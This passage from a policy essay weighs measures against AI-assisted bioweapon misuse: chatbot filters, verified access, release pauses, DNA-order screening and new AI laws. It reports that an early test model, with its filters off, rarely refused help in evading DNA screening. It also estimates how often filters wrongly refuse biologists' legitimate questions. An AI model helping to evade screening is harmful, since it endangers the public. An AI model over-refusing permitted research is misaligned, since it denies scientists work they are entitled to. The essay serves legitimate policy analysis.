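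The 0.05% rate is an average over everyone who uses the chatbot, including people asking for recipes and computer code, so the rate for biology questions could be much higher. If 1% of all requests concerned biology and every wrongful refusal fell on those, the newer filters would wrongly block 5% of biology questions, and the prototype would have blocked 38%. Nobody seems to have published the rate for working biologists, so complaints like the one from the anonymous biologist who wrote about Fable 5 are hard to check.

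The protections are easy to reverse, and Anthropic said it might remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Active Site's later trial, which used models from mid-2025 with their filters off, found no significant benefit to beginners, so the protections may have come before they were needed. But by February 2026, Transformer reports, Anthropic was applying the same level of protection to Opus 4.6 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", and no longer only because it was unsure. Those capabilities were demonstrated in tests, and the company was still uncertain about their effect in the real world.

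If AI added no biological danger, the filters would have no purpose, but the security controls would still be worth having because they also protect an expensive product from ordinary thieves.

### OpenAI's changing ratings

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, which its *Preparedness Framework* defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the summer of 2025, the company decided to treat two products as High, first a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer and then the reasoning version of GPT-5. In the safety documents for both, *ChatGPT agent* and *GPT-5*, OpenAI acknowledges that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the products had reached the threshold and calls the decision precautionary.

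The reported downgrade of GPT-5 that autumn shows how easily a company can undo such a decision. A precaution based on uncertainty should end when the uncertainty does, because companies would otherwise be reluctant to take any. However, press accounts of the downgrade mention employees' continuing worries and executives' dislike of refusals, but no test result that would have justified it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI had learned that the model was safer than it feared or had grown tired of the precaution's drawbacks.

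OpenAI soon became more cautious again. In December 2025 it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe harm, according to Transformer. During 2026 it extended the High rating to models for everyday use, beginning with the model described in its *GPT-5.5 Instant*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* gives the same rating to models that the company was introducing across ChatGPT, including for free users. The safeguards now cover more users and can interfere with more harmless questions.

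Outside testing in the autumn of 2026 found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra in time for OpenAI to fix it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model with different safeguards switched off. With the outer filters disabled, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening, although comparable versions of earlier models had refused them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The complete system, with its filters on, had refused them throughout.

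SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The test supports using several layers of protection, since the filters would have blocked what the model failed to refuse. It also shows that outside testing need not delay a release for long, at least if the company can fix the problem within days.

### Verified users and withheld models

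A filter gives a vaccine researcher and a stranger the same response if they ask the same question. Companies can avoid refusing some legitimate requests by checking who users are and giving approved scientists a less restricted model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life-science model, lists "trust-based access" among its safeguards. Transformer reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, has recommended a similar system for the riskier biological design tools.

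Verification could spare scientists many wrongful refusals. If filters wrongly block 5% of legitimate biology questions and verified users ask 80% of those questions, lifting the filters for verified users would cut the overall rate to 1%. The remaining wrongful refusals would affect students, independent researchers and people at little-known institutions, who may find it hardest to prove that they are legitimate. A company can end verification by opening the model to everyone, but it can't take back what an approved user has already learned.

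The best evidence for verified access concerns trained people, such as Anthropic's finding that its models save specialists time. But trained people are also the most likely to pass the check. The army microbiologist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would have had excellent credentials. Verification is therefore better at keeping out impostors than insiders, and companies would still need to monitor approved users.

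Some models are not generally available. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reported in July that only certain "trusted" American organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos, mainly because of its hacking capabilities. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has paused the general release of all new frontier models, meaning its most advanced ones, until its filters against misuse improve.

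The pause is probably the most expensive precaution that any AI company has taken against misuse. Anthropic gives up revenue, and honest users, including biologists, wait longer for better tools. Two of Anthropic's earlier findings help explain the decision. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it disclosed that its filters had let a strong model draft an entire application for risky virus research. But the pause concerns misuse in general, so biological risk doesn't fully explain it.

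Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, but users can't recover the months of research they lose. How long the pause lasts depends on how good the filters have to be. The company has said it is "probably impossible" to make a model that nobody can trick, so a pause that waited for perfect filters would probably never end. The pause would achieve nothing if AI added no danger in biology or any other field.

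### Checking orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA receive a sequence as a text file and mail the molecule to the customer. In 2002 scientists announced that they had built poliovirus this way. In 2017, according to Transformer, another team built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from about $100,000 worth of ordered DNA. Both teams were experts working without chatbots. The case for screening orders therefore rests on laboratory demonstrations, which most measures against AI misuse lack.

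Screening software compares each order with a list of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous germs or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If an order resembles something on the list, a specialist reviews it, and the supplier may ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

Most of this screening is automatic, but the specialists are expensive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, explains in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that screening costs are roughly fixed while the price of DNA keeps falling. Suppliers that skip screening can therefore undercut those that do it, which is why many responsible suppliers want the law to require it.

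The nucleic acid synthesis industry began screening orders voluntarily in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). An order by President Joe Biden led to an April 2024 framework under which federally funded scientists would have to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The deadline in his order passed without a replacement, and as of February 2026 no one in the United States was required to screen orders, according to Transformer.

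The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy DNA, and the machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Under the old framework, suppliers could choose their own screening software and declare their own compliance. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the software and try to trick the suppliers. Suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New DNA printers must run only jobs that an approved screening system has cleared. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

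The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover private companies or individuals who take no federal money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that biosecurity specialists gave it qualified praise. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who tested ChatGPT for the White House, expects safety officers at research institutions to have a heavy workload. Gronvall pointed out that scientists can alter germs without ordering synthetic DNA, and that the rules apply to new printers but not to those already in laboratories.

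Congress could close the largest gap by passing the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. The bill would cover every supplier that sells to people in the United States. Suppliers would have to screen orders and customers and undergo audits, including surprise tests. They would also share information about suspicious orders, because no single supplier sees everything a customer buys. Universities with a good record could get faster checks, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. Courts could impose penalties of up to $500,000 on individuals and $750,000 on organisations. The Commerce Department would have to review its rules at least every two years, which makes the bill easier to adjust than most laws.

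As of December 2026, neither the Cotton-Klobuchar bill nor a House bill on the same subject had become law. Members introduced the House bill on 31 August and sent it to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities*. A narrower measure, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), supports the development of screening standards. It got further, reaching the Senate on 21 July, according to BillTrack50. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

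### Why sceptics want DNA screening too

In June 2026, an open letter called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the signatories, who include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives of DNA companies, and Sayash Kapoor, who thinks resilience deserves priority over restrictions on AI. NSCEB (2026), a federal commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories when the letter came out, and more people signed later.

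The letter acknowledges that the evidence on AI and present-day biological threats is "genuinely mixed", but says that support for screening DNA orders "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Someone who thinks chatbots are useless to terrorists can support screening, because a trained virologist may need to order DNA even without a chatbot. Someone who thinks chatbots are dangerous wants it to be harder to turn a good plan into a physical pathogen. Someone who dislikes restrictions on software can accept a check on a physical product, particularly one that many suppliers already carry out.

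By a rough calculation, screening would be worth its cost even if it removed only a small part of the risk of an epidemic. Experts estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% without any further advance in AI. At $10 million a death, that is an expected loss of $3 billion a year. If universal screening cost $50 million a year, an invented figure, it would pay for itself by removing a sixtieth of that risk. Part of the 0.3% comes from accidents and state programmes that screening would not stop, so it would have to remove a larger share of the remaining risk. The calculation does not assume that AI makes attacks easier.

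AI might still help people get past screening. In tests that Anthropic reported in early 2026, no model could reliably design orders that both escaped screening and worked in the laboratory. That result is nearly a year old, and the SecureBio finding shows that companies also have to stop their models from trying. This is why NTI wants NIST to test screening software against sequences designed by AI.

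Self-interest helps explain the rare agreement on screening. AI companies lose nothing from a rule that another industry pays for, and large DNA suppliers gain if smaller competitors have to pay for the same checks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, supports a mandatory system but warns that the industry could gain too much influence over its regulator. She also argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues for screening on commercial grounds. These motives don't make screening less useful, but they are a reason to check that the rules don't simply protect the biggest suppliers.

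### What the new AI laws demand

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It names expert-level help in making or releasing a biological weapon as one route to such harm.

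Under SB 53 the risk must be "foreseeable and material", but nobody has to show that an attack has happened or is likely. The definition leaves out information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, so the law includes the sceptics' test of marginal risk. SB 53 also lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A company with a weak plan can therefore comply by following it, although the public can read the plan and complain.

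New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the Californian law. It creates a new state office to oversee developers and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more evidence from developers. Companies sign it voluntarily to meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess whether those models could help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons. They must say in advance what level of risk they would accept, leave a margin for error, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. A lack of proof that a model is dangerous is not enough to meet this standard. But each company makes this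 judgement itself, so two companies could reach different conclusions from similar tests.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Cyprus Mail reports that Trump has signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, three bills before Congress in December 2026 would each set up a regulator that could block dangerous models. They are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would shift the burden of proof from the government to the developer.

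If AI added no biological danger, published safety plans would still be useful for other risks, such as cyberattacks. Compulsory approval would be harder to defend on biological grounds alone, since it delays every advanced model to catch the few that might be dangerous. All these laws are slower to reverse than a company's filter, because a legislature has to change them.

### Rules that would make the danger easier to see

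The new reporting duties mostly start after someone has been harmed. SB 53 covers incidents such as harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after the theft of a model's weights, and a model that dangerously deceives its developer. These categories don't cover a user who asks how to make ricin and mentions killing his parents, or the scientists in Anthropic's five cases. Under these laws, the public would still have depended on a newspaper and a voluntary report to learn of these cases, as it did in 2026.

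A duty to report precursors would fill that gap. AI companies could confidentially tell a government office about each case their reviewers considered serious, and the office could publish yearly totals. Sceptics would benefit as much as anyone, because a few years with little reported would be much stronger evidence for their view if precursors were more likely to be reported. AI companies see only part of what attackers do, though, so the office would also need reports from DNA suppliers and the police.

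Companies can also warn one another, so that a person banned from one chatbot doesn't just move to another. Anthropic says it shares what it learns about misuse with the authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which lets it decide whether to report a case that may embarrass it. A legal duty to report would limit that discretion, and legal protection for companies that report in good faith would remove one reason to stay silent.

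Investigators need records as well as reports. The open letter calls for DNA suppliers to keep records of all orders, even those that look harmless on their own, so that officials could trace a germ to its source after an attack. It predicts that this would deter some attackers. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, finds that the United States is still not fully ready to work out who is responsible for a biological attack.

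The objection to these measures is that they reduce privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and violent thoughts they will never act on. Thieves could steal records of these conversations, divorce lawyers could demand them, and a future government could search them for political opponents. If users know that a company keeps their conversations and may pass them on, some will stop asking about things they need to know. An order for synthetic DNA can also reveal what drug a company is developing.

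Defenders of record-keeping reply that it can be narrow. A company could keep only the conversations its reviewers judged serious, delete them after a fixed period, and require a court order before anyone else reads them. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, the company would keep about 12,000 people's conversations. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill similarly requires suppliers to share information in ways that protect customers, and exempts that information from public records requests.

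Keeping only flagged records works well for chatbots, although it loses the conversations of careful attackers whom nobody flagged. It works less well for DNA, because tracing a germ requires records of orders that seemed harmless. But DNA orders are less private than chats, since they are commercial transactions with a known supplier, and most people never place one. Keeping records of all DNA orders but few chats is a reasonable compromise.

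Regular trials would not intrude on anyone's privacy. Active Site's trial was too small to detect a doubling in the beginners' success rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, or 640 in total. At Active Site's cost per person, a trial of that size would cost about $8 million. A government could repeat it every year for less than a hundredth of the price of the $1 billion measure discussed earlier. If AI added no danger, these trials would be the best way to find that out.

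Trial results only help if someone has already agreed how to respond to them. For example, a government could announce that it would require verified access if chatbot users' success rate beat the control group's by ten percentage points, and would ask companies to loosen their filters if two trials in a row ruled out a doubling of the success rate. It would keep the rules unchanged after any result in between, until the next trial. The government would need a separate test for trained biologists, since a trial of beginners provides little evidence about them.

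Companies' own thresholds are less dependable because companies can rewrite them. According to Transformer, Anthropic had promised to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the level below, but had not officially done so by February 2026. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections, as long as overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. That may be realistic, since one company's filters achieve little if attackers can use another's model, but it also lets the least careful competitor lower everyone's standards. SB 53 provides a modest remedy by requiring large developers to publish any important change to their plans, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

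The table compares the main measures, including some that governments have only proposed.

| Measure | Evidence needed to justify it | Main cost | Ease of reversal | Worth having if AI adds no biological danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot filters | Tests that can't rule out dangerous help | Refused questions and extra computing | Easy | No |
| Access for verified users | Signs that a model helps trained people | Delay or exclusion for scientists without credentials | Easy | No |
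| Pause on general release | Good reason to think a model is dangerous and its filters too weak | Lost revenue and slower research | Easy to end, but lost time is gone | Only for other dangers |
| DNA screening | Proof that people can build viruses from ordered DNA | Specialists' time, delays and record-keeping | Easy for the federal policy, slower for a law | Yes |
| Published safety plans | A foreseeable risk | Paperwork and legal exposure | Needs a new law | Partly, for other dangers |
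| Approval before release | Strong evidence that some new models are dangerous | Delay for every advanced model | Needs a new law | Only for other dangers |
| Reports of precursors | Very little | Privacy and mistaken suspicion | Easy to stop, but nobody can undo a disclosure | Yes, as a check |
| Yearly laboratory trials | Very little | About $8 million each | Easy | Yes, as a check |
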